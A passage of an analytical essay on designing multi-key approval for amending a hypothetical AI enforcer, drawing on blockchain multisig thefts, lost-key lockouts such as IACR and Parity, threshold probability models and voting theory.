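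Few networks meet the standard. In 2025 CryptoSlate's *Base becomes 10th L2 network to reach at least Stage 1 decentralization* counted ten out of 62 networks at Stage 1 or above. Later that year L2BEAT applied stricter definitions to all 136 projects on its list. Bankless reports that only 26 kept their status as layer-2 networks and eight had reached Stage 1. Because the definitions changed, the two counts don't show a decline. The ratings measure how widely a network spreads control, so a highly rated network can still have serious bugs.

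A council can meet these criteria and still be unable to do its job. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* gives the example of a network where three of the 12 council members could in principle keep the system running if its operator disappeared. In practice they would need a lot of computing equipment and coordination, and might not manage it in time. Arbitrum's council also relied on developers to write the transaction that froze the ether. Key-holders for an AI enforcer would probably depend on specialists even more, since very few people can retrain a large AI system or check what the retraining did. If those specialists all worked for the company that built the enforcer, the company could block an amendment by refusing to prepare it, even if it held no keys.

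## Thefts from systems guarded by several keys

Many blockchain systems that require several signatures also hold a lot of money, so thieves have often attacked them. In most of the largest thefts, the signature check worked as designed, and the software carried out the order after counting enough valid signatures. But the signatures depended on fewer independent people than the rule implied. The nominal threshold is the number of approvals the software requires, while the effective threshold is the smallest number of separate people or organisations an attacker has to compromise or deceive to get those approvals.

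Several of the thefts were from cross-chain bridges, which let people use an asset from one blockchain on another. A bridge locks the asset on its home chain, issues a substitute on the other, and releases the original when somebody returns the substitute. Neither chain can read the other's records, so the bridge relies on computers called validators and releases the original when enough of them have signed a message confirming the return.

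Molly White, who writes about cryptocurrency, compares the substitutes to casino chips, which lose their value if the cashier runs out of money. A theft from a bridge therefore hurts everyone who holds the substitutes.

### Ronin and the forgotten permission

Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, and its bridge had nine validators. Fortune (2022) reported that five of them had to approve every deposit or withdrawal. On 23 March 2022 thieves obtained five approvals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar), together worth more than $600 million.

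According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, four of the nine keys belonged to Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game. The thieves got into its systems by deceiving an employee, but they needed a fifth signature. The Axie DAO, the game's community organisation, had let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf in November 2021, when the company was struggling to handle a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the thieves could use Sky Mavis's systems to get the DAO's signature.

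Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of breaking into any one organisation (the figure is invented). If nine separate organisations had held the keys, the chance of breaking into at least five in the same year would have been less than one in two million. The chance was instead 2%, because breaking into one organisation was enough.

Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Ronin says that adding validators fixed the vulnerability, and it set a long-term goal of more than 100. This seems to miss part of the problem, because a hundred validators would help only if many different organisations ran them and somebody cancelled old permissions. Ronin's plan to require a person to be involved in very large withdrawals looks more useful.

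Key-holders for an AI enforcer would probably want to delegate sometimes, for instance when they are ill. A delegation that expired automatically would be much safer than one that somebody had to remember to cancel.

### Harmony and Multichain

Harmony's bridge required signatures from only two of its five keys. In June 2022 thieves stole enough keys to take about $100 million, a theft the FBI also blamed on the Lazarus Group. The low threshold made deadlock unlikely, since four key-holders would have to be missing, but it gave poor protection against theft. Harmony later raised the threshold to four.

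Multichain, which ran bridges between many blockchains, used threshold signatures and kept the shares on separate servers, which seemed a stronger design. In May 2023 Chinese police arrested its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The rest of the team later said that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account and that they couldn't log in. In July an unidentified person or group moved more than $120 million out of the bridges.

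This version of events comes mainly from the team, which had an obvious interest in blaming a man who couldn't reply. If it is accurate, Multichain suffered capture and deadlock at once, because anyone with access to that one man's account could move the money and his colleagues couldn't stop them.

Users could not detect the problem from the signatures, so they had to rely on what Multichain told them. Designers of an AI enforcer could bring in outside inspectors to check who can log in to each key-holder's equipment and who pays for it.

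### Bybit and the false display

In February 2025, hackers stole from the exchange Bybit by deceiving the legitimate holders of its keys. Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from a wallet that needed several signatures. The hackers had tampered with the website of Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare and display its transactions. The signers, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, saw the transfer they expected, but the message they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.

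The hackers took nearly $1.5 billion. In April 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) still called it the largest cryptocurrency attack in history. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that researchers usually treat as part of Lazarus.

The screen at Bybit was false, so even a careful reader would have approved the transfer, whereas Citibank's approvers had misread a confusing screen. The hackers needed to compromise only the supplier of the display, so the effective threshold was one.

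Signers can protect themselves by checking the message outside the website that presents it. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) describes a tool that lets each signer download a transaction and calculate its hash on their own machine, so that a tampered server can't substitute a different one. This wouldn't help a signer whose own machine was compromised, but a thief would have to compromise several machines instead of one website.

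### Drift and the approvals signed in advance

Drift, a trading system on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), two of the five members of its Security Council could take any administrative action, and there was no timelock.

Solana normally rejects a signed transaction if nobody submits it within about a minute. An optional feature keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, which is convenient for people who sign on an offline computer. BlockSec infers that at least two council members had signed transactions using this feature by 23 March, and that the attackers were holding those transactions to submit later.

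On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership and moved its powers to a new multisig, which made the signatures collected under the old one useless. By 30 March the attackers had two valid approvals again. In *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, c4lvin (2026) takes this as a sign that they had penetrated Drift deeply. BlockSec suggests the handover may have helped them, because signers expect administrative requests at such times and approve them more readily. The blockchain's records can't show what the signers believed they were signing.

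The attackers submitted the approvals about a minute after Drift had made a routine test withdrawal. The council members had unknowingly approved a change that made the attackers the administrator. That change alone allowed the attackers to make the system accept a nearly worthless token as valuable collateral and to lift the limits on withdrawals. They then borrowed real assets against the token in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

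Drift had commissioned several audits, and c4lvin points out that its code worked exactly as the auditors had verified. The audits did not cover how the council handled its keys. Even a one-day timelock might have saved most of the money, since the other council members could have seen the change of administrator and tried to stop it.

Accounts still differ on the size of the loss and how the attackers got the signatures. Drift put the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), while BlockSec counted $285.3 million from the attacker's withdrawals. BlockSec mentions phishing or misleading requests, and c4lvin thinks the attackers disguised the transactions as routine ones. Tricking council members into approving something they hadn't understood surely counts as social engineering (manipulating people into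 giving access), though Garcia writes that it wasn't exactly that.

The attackers' identity is less certain than in the Bybit case. Garcia reports that the analysis firm Elliptic found the activity consistent with earlier North Korean thefts. c4lvin, writing the day after the theft, withheld judgement, partly because the thieves moved the money along unusual routes, including a service whose operator could have frozen it. In *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, published in November, Greig (2026) still called the North Korean link alleged, though he described an elaborate operation involving fake companies.

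Expiry dates on amendments would help protect an enforcer against stored approvals like these. The enforcer should also void all pending approvals whenever a key-holder changes. Drift's change of membership did void the old approvals, but this delayed the attackers by only three days. A handover would therefore need particular care, both with new key-holders and with existing ones still learning new procedures.

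### KelpDAO and the single verifier

The stolen ether that Arbitrum's council froze in April 2026 came from a theft of 116,500 rsETH tokens from a bridge run by KelpDAO. The bridge used software from the company LayerZero that lets each application choose how many independent services, called verifiers, must confirm a message from another blockchain. KelpDAO's bridge required one verifier, and LayerZero ran it.

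That verifier was a kind of multisig, with several servers signing each message. But LayerZero (2026) acknowledges that it held all the signing keys itself, and the servers depended on the same few sources of information about other blockchains. In March, attackers deceived a LayerZero developer and used the access to tamper with two of these sources. They then attacked outside sources so that the verifier had to rely on the altered ones. The verifier confirmed a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released the tokens.

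Nobody stole a signing key. According to CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026), the verifier signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, before KelpDAO paused its contracts. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, security companies that LayerZero hired, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence and to the North Korean group TraderTraitor with medium confidence.

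The two companies agree that one verifier's approval was enough, but each blames the other for that setup. LayerZero said in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, that KelpDAO had chosen a single verifier against LayerZero's advice and that the protocol had worked as intended. According to Unchained, KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had never specifically recommended changing it, although the two teams had been in contact since January 2024.

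In May KelpDAO released screenshots of messages, including one in which a LayerZero employee apparently said there was "no problem" with using the defaults. CoinDesk couldn't authenticate that message. KelpDAO also cited data showing that 47% of about 2,665 active LayerZero applications relied on one verifier. LayerZero answered that its defaults used several verifiers on almost all routes, and that where a template listed only one, that verifier was a dummy that rejected every message. It said KelpDAO had started with more than one verifier and then reduced the number.

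The security company OpenZeppelin partly supports both sides. It says LayerZero recommended at least two verifiers in its documentation, but KelpDAO used a default of one. The blockchain's records should show whether the bridge ever required two. Even if the bridge once did, LayerZero could have checked which bridges depended on its verifier alone, but it kept signing for them. On 8 May, LayerZero apologised and conceded that it shouldn't have acted as the only verifier for high-value transactions, which it now refuses to do. KelpDAO made a bad choice, or at least never corrected one, but LayerZero was in a better position to see the danger across all its customers.

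According to LayerZero's report, an ordinary account with a single private key also controlled the security settings of KelpDAO's bridge. Even if the bridge had required ten verifiers, whoever held that key could have reduced the number to one. LayerZero now advises its customers to put those settings under a multisig, and an enforcer's threshold would need the same protection.

Requiring two verifiers helps only if they are independent. KelpDAO alleged that many of the same accounts had administrator rights over LayerZero's verifier and one run by another company, Nethermind. CoinDesk hadn't verified this. In LayerZero's design, administrators can deliver signatures but can't create them, so the overlap alone wouldn't let anyone forge both approvals, but it would be a reason to check who else had access to each verifier's systems.

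### Binance and the automatic signer

In the largest theft so far, on 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Exchanges keep some of their money in wallets from which software pays customers automatically, because there are too many withdrawals for people to approve by hand.

According to Binance's report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly by inviting a job-hunting engineer to a series of fake interviews. They then used stolen credentials to send orders to Binance's signing service. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that nobody took Binance's keys, since its own systems signed everything the attackers wrote. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement.

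Some of the damage continued because Binance couldn't quickly cancel the attackers' access. One signature had given them lasting control of a wallet holding more than $2.5 billion, and Donnelly notes that changing the wallet's key wouldn't have ended that control. Greig reports that Binance lost time working out how to revoke access during the attack. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

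An enforcer that needed only a few approvals a year wouldn't have to sign anything automatically, which would remove much of this risk. But its key-holders should rehearse cancelling a stolen key or permission, since they may have only minutes to do it.

### How much theft involves stolen keys

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, attributed about 44% of the value stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys. This figure includes thefts from accounts protected by a single key, so it doesn't measure how often systems with several key-holders fail.

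Figures like this also depend on how the analyst classifies a few very large thefts. Garcia cites Chainalysis's estimate that North Korea stole $2 billion in 2025, about 60% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly $3.3 billion. The Bybit theft would be about 45% of that. Bybit's signers kept their keys but signed the wrong message, so the share of the year's losses attributed to key compromise changes by about 45 percentage points depending on whether the analyst counts this theft as one. The same question arises for Drift, KelpDAO and Binance.

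Like the record of bank errors, these totals leave out the attempts that a second approver stopped. They also leave out attackers who saw a high threshold and chose another target. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, but most of them seem to have targeted employees and their computers, and it isn't clear that stopping any of them required someone to refuse a signature.

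A system can also go years without a theft and still be unsafe. If the 47% figure is right, about 1,250 applications had KelpDAO's weakness, and the attackers robbed one of them in April. The operators of the others might have taken their clean record as proof that one verifier was enough.

### Nominal and effective thresholds

The effective thresholds below are estimates based on what the attackers needed in each case.

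| System | Nominal threshold | Effective threshold | Loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | 1: Sky Mavis, which held four keys and could still obtain a fifth signature | Over $600 million | North Korea (FBI) |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 keys | 2 at most | About $100 million | North Korea (FBI) |
| Multichain, 2023 | Several servers, each with a share | 1: the chief executive's cloud account | Over $120 million | Unknown |
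| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers | 1: the supplier of the display | Nearly $1.5 billion | North Korea (FBI) |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 council members | 2: members who signed without understanding | About $285 million | North Korea suspected |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | 1 verifier, with several signing servers | 1: LayerZero | About $292 million | North Korea (CrowdStrike and Mandiant) |

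## Lost keys and permanent lockout

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the academic society that runs the main cryptography conferences, had to void its own election. One of the three key holders had lost a key, so the association couldn't read the result.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) votes online with Helios, a system that adds up the ballots while they are still encrypted, so that only the totals need decrypting. The three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and decryption needed all three parts (IACR, 2025). This stopped any two of them from fixing the outcome or reading individual votes. But one member irretrievably lost his part, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", and nobody could decrypt the totals. The association started a new election on 21 November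 with the same candidates and list of voters.

*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) names the trustee as Moti Yung, who resigned from the role. Yung, Herzberg, Jarecki and another colleague had written the 1995 paper on refreshing shares, so the key wasn't lost through ignorance of the subject.

For the new election the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees a written procedure. The new rule survives one lost key, but readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that it also lets two trustees collude to decrypt votes without the third, which the old rule prevented. One reader suggested 3-of-5, which would survive two lost keys and still require three trustees to collude. That seems better, though the association would have had to find two trustees from outside its three-member committee. Its voting software, Helios, may also have limited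 its choice at first. According to Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), Helios didn't yet support decryption by only some of the trustees, although other people had built versions that did.

The association recovered from the mistake in about a month because it could ask its members to vote again. An AI enforcer's key-holders would not have that option. If they lost too many keys, someone outside the system would need the power to install new ones, and an enforcer built to resist outsiders would treat that person as an attacker.

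### QuadrigaCX

Anyone could see on the election's public page that two trustees had supplied their parts of the decryption and the third hadn't. Customers of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, couldn't check anything similar.

On 14 January 2019 the exchange announced that its founder, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the month before. He was reportedly the only person with the keys to its customers' cryptocurrency. By 5 February the exchange had closed and sought protection from its creditors, and many people assumed that a fortune remained on the blockchain, inaccessible because Cotten had not passed on his keys.

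Staff at the Ontario Securities Commission investigated the case for about ten months. The commission's report, *QuadrigaCX* (June 2020), found instead that most of the money was gone before Cotten died. Customers lost at least C$169 million. About C$115 million of that came from Cotten's trading on his own exchange, where he opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that didn't exist and traded against real customers. When he lost, he paid withdrawals out of other customers' deposits. He lost another C$28 million of customers' assets on three outside exchanges and spent millions on himself. The exchange had almost nothing left in its last months.

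Those two trading losses account for all but about C$26 million of the shortfall, and that remainder includes whatever Cotten spent. Even if lost keys accounted for all of the remainder, which they plainly don't, they would explain only 15% of the total. The report gives the staff's views, which no tribunal has tested and Cotten couldn't answer. But CoinDesk's *Quadriga Was a Ponzi Scheme, Ontario Securities Regulator Says* (2020) notes that Ernst & Young, the court-appointed auditor, had already made similar allegations.

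QuadrigaCX is therefore a poor example of lockout, though people still use it as one. It shows instead what can happen when nobody can check a sole custodian. Cotten had run the company alone since 2016, without proper books. Customers could not verify its claims about how it stored their assets, so they could not tell a full wallet with a lost key from an empty one.

An enforcer's operators could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking every key-holder to sign a dated test message a few times a year. A valid signature would prove that somebody could still use the key. If one key-holder failed the test, the others could replace that key while they still had a quorum. The test message would need a format that the enforcer could never accept as an amendment, since attackers have tricked signers with requests that looked routine.

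### Coins that haven't moved

The largest body of evidence on lost keys comes from Bitcoin, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who loses the private key to a bitcoin can never spend it, so the public record shows it staying at the same address. A coin whose owner has the key but doesn't want to sell looks the same. A few coins are certainly lost, because someone sent them to an address for which no usable key can exist. For the rest, analysts have to guess from how long the coins have gone without moving.

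Chainalysis estimated in 2017 that between 2.78 million and 3.79 million bitcoins were lost, or 17% to 23% of those in existence. It sorted coins by age and activity and estimated the proportion lost in each group. In 2020 it used a simpler rule, treating coins that hadn't moved for at least five years as lost, and got about 3.7 million. Both methods treat long inactivity as a sign of loss, so the second estimate doesn't confirm the first, even though it falls within the earlier range. Any such estimate also depends heavily on how it treats roughly a million coins thought to belong to Bitcoin's pseudonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, who may be dead, may have destroyed the keys, or may have chosen not to spend the coins.

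Some owners leave their bitcoins untouched for more than five years, and the five-year rule wrongly counts those coins as lost. In July 2025 somebody moved about 80,000 bitcoins that had been untouched for 14 years, and the investment firm Galaxy Digital sold them for the owner for more than $9 billion.

Even a perfect count of lost coins wouldn't measure how often a group with several keys locks itself out, because many of those coins probably belonged to individuals with one key who threw away a hard drive when bitcoins were worth very little. A key-holder with a public office and a written procedure should be less likely to lose a key, though Yung lost his despite holding an office and understanding well what the key was for.

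### The Parity freeze

In November 2017, the owners of hundreds of shared Ethereum wallets were locked out even though they had lost no keys. The software company Parity had designed its multisig wallets as very small programs. Each held its owners' ether and a list of the owners, and passed nearly every request to one shared program, called a library, which had the code to carry it out. This saved the cost of publishing the same code hundreds of times.

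Each wallet's owners had registered themselves when they set it up, but nobody had registered as the library's owner. On 6 November a user called devops199, who apparently thought the library was an ordinary wallet, ran its set-up function, became its owner, and then used the owner's power to delete it. According to Sophos, Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether. That ether was worth about $150 million at the time, and would have been worth about $1.2 billion in April 2026, when Arbitrum's council froze the KelpDAO thief's funds.

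Every owner could still produce a valid signature, but the code that was supposed to act on it no longer existed. Spare keys didn't help, so 2-of-3 and 5-of-9 wallets failed in the same way. An enforcer could also fail this way if all its key-holders relied on one program to count their approvals and that program broke.

The fault was avoidable. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, somebody publicly reported it in August and recommended that Parity run the set-up function itself. Parity read this as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* argues that an upgrade mechanism could have switched the wallets to safe code. That is probably true, but whoever controlled the upgrades could also have switched all 587 wallets to code that emptied them.

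### Eight years of rescue proposals

Only a change to Ethereum itself could restore the library. Fortune (2017) quoted Patrick McCorry, then a university researcher and later the Arbitrum Foundation official who defended its council's freeze, as saying that this would take a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that everyone running its software has to adopt. Ethereum had made a similar change in 2016 to return about $50 million of stolen ether, but some users refused to adopt it and kept the old version running as a separate currency.

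In *EIP-867*, Phifer, Levy and Youngblom (2018) tried to create a standard process for recovering lost funds, after observing that recovery requests almost never succeed. Approved requests could have moved ether from one address to another or placed new code at an address. Two months later, Schoedon's *EIP-999* (2018) proposed only to restore a corrected copy of the one deleted library.

The case for the rescue was fairly strong. A developer quoted in CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* favoured rescues when the cost is small compared with the sum at stake, the owner is unambiguous and the funds are definitely locked up, and thought this one met all three conditions. No other user would have lost any ether.

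Opponents worried mainly that if developers could rescue one group, everyone else with lost ether would ask for the same, and somebody would have to choose between them. One critic asked how much Parity might rationally spend on bribes to be chosen. Others thought a rescue would reward a company that hadn't properly audited code securing so much money. Schoedon noticed that the objections to the two proposals conflicted, since people had rejected the general process because they thought rescues should be rare exceptions, and then rejected the single rescue because it helped only one group.

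Ether holders voted against the rescue in an informal poll that Schoedon hadn't endorsed. Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has no intention of splitting Ethereum over 513000 stranded ETH* reports that Parity promised not to split the network over the stranded ether. That largely settled the matter, because no council could order the change and a large minority would have refused to install it.

Later proposals tried to avoid these objections. In 2019 Wieczner reported in *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency* that some people hoped a routine upgrade might allow someone to publish new code at the library's old address. That person would first have to find inputs that produce that exact address, which would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. In November 2025 a group of owners proposed the *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)*, which would compensate victims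 with new tokens backed by voluntary donors and give a council some discretion over claims. One supporter told critics of the council that Ethereum's development already depends on a "council-like" process. That is true, but the developers don't normally decide who gets paid.

The newest proposal, *EIP-XXXX*, comes from supporters of the owners and has no number yet. It sets criteria for restoring any shared library that an outsider has destroyed through a flaw, without naming a specific address. Under its main route, the owners of at least half the affected ether would have to consent, with less than 10% opposed. Any one owner could consent for a shared wallet, but opposing would require the wallet's full quorum.

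These rules could greatly concentrate the decision. The proposal is right that most of the affected parties weren't Parity, but OpenZeppelin estimated early on that the Web3 Foundation owned more than 300,000 of the frozen ether, which would be about 58% of it. If that ether is in one wallet, a single key-holder could give the necessary consent alone. The harm would be limited, because restoring the library would only give each wallet back its original threshold, but the same rule would be terrible for approving anything more dangerous.

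The proposal's supporters want an answer soon because Ethereum's developers plan to clear out long-unused data, which could include the frozen wallets. A reply on the forum predicted that developers would ignore the idea because of the precedent it would set. Arbitrum's council could presumably have repaired a similar fault on its own network within days, with nine signatures. Ethereum has no such council, so nobody can rescue the wallets' owners or use the same method to move a user's money.

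### Ways back in

A group can prepare for lost keys in several ways, and each of them gives an attacker something new to aim at.

The simplest protection against lost keys is to issue spare shares, as in a 3-of-5 scheme. But any of ten groups of three could then betray the system, compared with only one group in a 3-of-3 scheme. Key-holders can instead keep copies of their own keys, though a thief might take a copy from a drawer without the owner noticing for years. ICANN's arrangement for the root key is safer, because the recovery cards are useless without the encrypted backups in its safes.

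A dead-man transfer passes a key-holder's seat to a successor, named in advance, if the key-holder stops checking in. This works well when a key-holder dies suddenly, but it also gives the successor a reason to want the key-holder dead or out of contact. A government could get control of a seat by bribing the successor and then jailing the key-holder until the transfer takes effect. A warning and a few months' grace would protect a key-holder who had merely forgotten to check in, but not one who was kept from checking in by being in jail.

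A court or another institution could hold a spare key in escrow and release it on proof of death or incapacity. Unlike software, a court can ask for a death certificate and hear from the family. But whoever controls the court, or can fool it with forged papers, can get the key. The danger grows if several key-holders choose the same institution, since under a 5-of-7 rule a court holding five spare keys could approve changes by itself. Using different institutions in different countries would be safer, as would giving each one only the power to approve a replacement public key, which everyone could see and challenge.

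Friends or colleagues can help an owner recover from a lost key. *ERC-5883* (Dinhobl and Riedl, 2022) proposed a standard under which tokens in an inaccessible account move to a new one once enough other people approve. However, these people could also collude to empty the account while its owner is on holiday.

The last remedy, lowering the threshold after a long period without approvals, is the easiest to abuse. If a 5-of-7 rule falls to 3-of-7 after five years without an approval, three key-holders who want control could take it. They could block every amendment under the 5-of-7 rule by refusing to sign, then run the enforcer alone once the threshold fell. The threshold could also fall needlessly if the enforcer worked well and needed no amendments for five years.

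Lowering the threshold after missed check-ins would be better than lowering it after missed amendments, because a living key-holder who disagreed could keep it from falling by checking in. An attacker would have to silence people rather than just wait. But the enforcer still couldn't tell whether a silent key-holder had died, lost the key or gone to prison, just as nobody can tell whether an unspent bitcoin is lost or its owner is holding on to it. It is also hard to choose how long to wait, since five years is a long time to leave a badly misread clause in force and five months is shorter than many prison sentences.

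## Choosing how many approvals to require

Requiring more approvals makes capture less likely and deadlock more likely. One probability can change far more than the other, so designers need to work out both before choosing a threshold.

### Seven key-holders

Suppose each of n key-holders has a chance p of falling under an attacker's control in a given year, and a chance q of being unavailable when an amendment needs approval. If these misfortunes strike each person independently, the chances of failure under a t-of-n rule are

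capture = the sum of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) for k from t to n

deadlock = the sum of C(n, k) · (1 − q)^k · q^(n − k) for k from 0 to t − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The first formula adds up the chances that the attacker controls exactly t people, exactly t + 1, and so on. The second does the same for every case in which fewer than t people are available. The table uses seven key-holders, with p at 5% and q at 10%. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

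| Approvals required | Chance of capture in a year | Chance of deadlock in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 15% |
| 7 | Almost zero | 52% |

If capture and deadlock are equally harmful, four is the best threshold because it gives the lowest sum of the two chances. Five would be better only if capture were more than about 120 times as bad as deadlock. Capture could be that much worse for an AI enforcer, since a captured quorum could rewrite the rules permanently, while a deadlock may end when somebody recovers from an illness.

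The deadlock figures are too low because an attacker who controls a key-holder can also make that person refuse to sign. If key-holders under an attacker's control count as absent, the chance of deadlock with five approvals rises from 2.6% to 6.8%.

In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) studied a similar problem for people who guard their own money with several keys, and found that odd numbers of keys work better when keys can be stolen. Under a 4-of-7 rule, a thief who takes four keys can sign, and the owner, left with three, can't. An eighth key is one more to steal and adds no protection, because four thefts still defeat the owner. With a threshold of four the thief can sign, and with a threshold of five the owner can't. Among three-key arrangements, Eyal found the common 2-of-3 rule best in many settings.

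It might seem that better security would allow a lower threshold. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, conclude the opposite. In their model the best threshold, as a fraction of all the keys, is

τ = √(1/a − 1/b)

Here a measures how quickly the owner's chance of having enough keys falls as the threshold rises, and b measures the same for the attacker. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best threshold is 0.77 of the keys, or roughly 4-of-5. If a safe makes each extra approval a bigger obstacle for the attacker, as the paper assumes, then putting the keys in one raises b and therefore the best threshold. In the seven-person example, a safe might instead cut each person's risk of compromise from 5% to 1%. That leaves less theft for a high threshold to prevent, so the best threshold drops from four to three. In both models, key-holders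 who are more reliably available justify a higher threshold.

### One event that compromises several people

These figures assume that key-holders are compromised independently, an assumption that the largest thefts from shared accounts showed to be unsafe. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of an event that compromises four of the seven key-holders at once, such as a break-in at a company that employs them all. With a threshold of four, the yearly chance of capture rises from 0.019% to about 2.0%. With a threshold of five, it is about 0.3%, because the attacker still needs one of the other three key-holders. Over a century, the chance of capture is about 87% with a threshold of four and about 25% with a threshold of five.

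Five approvals are now better than four if capture is more than 1.3 times as bad as deadlock, down from 120 times. Doubling everyone's individual risk to 10% would matter much less. Without the common event, it would raise the chance of capture at four approvals to only 0.27%. Designers should therefore worry less about how trustworthy each key-holder is and more about what the key-holders have in common. A sensible minimum number of approvals is one more than the largest number of key-holders that any single event could compromise. Absences can share a cause too, as when the pandemic kept all of ICANN's officers from travelling.

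How much power the key-holders should have also depends on how often the software they can overrule is wrong. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) calculated this for blockchain networks where a council can overrule the software that checks withdrawals. He assumed that each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which covers both signing something wrong and failing to sign something right. A 4-of-7 council with full control then fails 0.27% of the time. A 6-of-8 council can impose a wrong answer only 0.002% of the time, but if the software fails, there is a 3.8% chance that the council can't correct it.

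On these figures, the 6-of-8 council is safer than the 4-of-7 one if the software's chance of failing is below about 7%. Having no council is safest only if that chance is below about 1 in 41,000. An enforcer that had to interpret treaties would be unlikely to be that reliable, so the calculation supports letting people correct it. Buterin warns that real council members can collude, or be compromised by the same hacker or the same threat, which would weaken the case for a council.

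### The price of agreement

Economists have asked much the same question about voting rules. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagined someone choosing a decision rule for a group they belong to. That person weighs external costs, the harm they expect from decisions others make against their interests, against decision-making costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when the person can veto anything harmful. Decision-making costs rise with the number required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

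This resembles the trade-off between capture and deadlock, but here people who are available may still refuse to approve so they can get a better deal. The binomial formula leaves this out. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why such refusals become a much bigger problem close to unanimity. If any five of seven key-holders can approve an amendment, one who demands a favour risks being left out, since the others can turn to somebody else. If all seven must approve, nobody can replace the one who refuses, and each can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement. The chance of deadlock under a 7-of-7 rule is therefore probably higher than 52%, and requiring only six helps more than the table shows.

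Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority and thought a group should use different rules for different decisions. They would require near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property or rights, and less agreement for others. An enforcer could likewise require four approvals to correct a translation and six to extend its powers. But somebody would have to decide which kind of amendment each one is, and a group with only four approvals would be tempted to classify an extension of powers as a correction.

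The theory fits an enforcer imperfectly for two reasons. First, it assumes that people choose the rule without knowing which side they will later be on, and Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance where a society is already divided into lasting hostile blocs. Two rival countries negotiating over an enforcer would already know which side they were on. Second, unanimity removes external costs only for those who have a vote, so if seven key-holders govern a billion people, requiring all seven to agree protects the seven but not the people they govern.

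The political scientist Rae (1975) argued against the ideal of unanimity on the grounds that nobody can escape being vulnerable to the authority of others and that a universal right of consent is impossible. This seems right, because under a unanimity rule anyone who likes the existing rules can block changes to them, even when those rules harm someone else.

### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, looked at how easily governments can change policy. He used the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree to a change. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each collective player become more united.

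Suppose three key-holders must all agree on the fine for some breach. Their ideal fines are 10, 20 and 60, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to their own. If the fine is already between 10 and 60, they can't change it, because any move takes it further from at least one key-holder's ideal. Adding a fourth key-holder who wants 40 leaves that range unchanged. If the original three instead included someone who wanted 15 rather than 60, the fine would be stuck only between 10 and 20. Under a 2-of-3 rule with the original three, it would be stuck only at 20.

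The number of key-holders is therefore a poor guide to how rigid an enforcer would be. Under a unanimity rule, nine key-holders with similar views might amend it more easily than two hostile ones. Tsebelis doesn't say whether rigidity is good, because that depends on whether the existing policy is good. He does argue that policies nobody can change tend to make governments or whole regimes less stable. Consistent with this, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that bodies such as upper houses of parliament were more likely to be weakened or abolished if they had a strong veto, unless their political make-up stayed close to that of the body they could block. People subject to an enforcer might have no lawful way to abolish a key-holder's veto, and would then have to live with it or attack the system.

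### The Polish liberum veto

The best-known test of requiring unanimity is the liberum veto in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had passed. The rule was meant to protect each noble's liberty against the king and the majority. The Sejm's lower house had roughly 170 deputies. If each of 170 deputies independently has a 1% chance of objecting, there is an 82% chance that at least one will.

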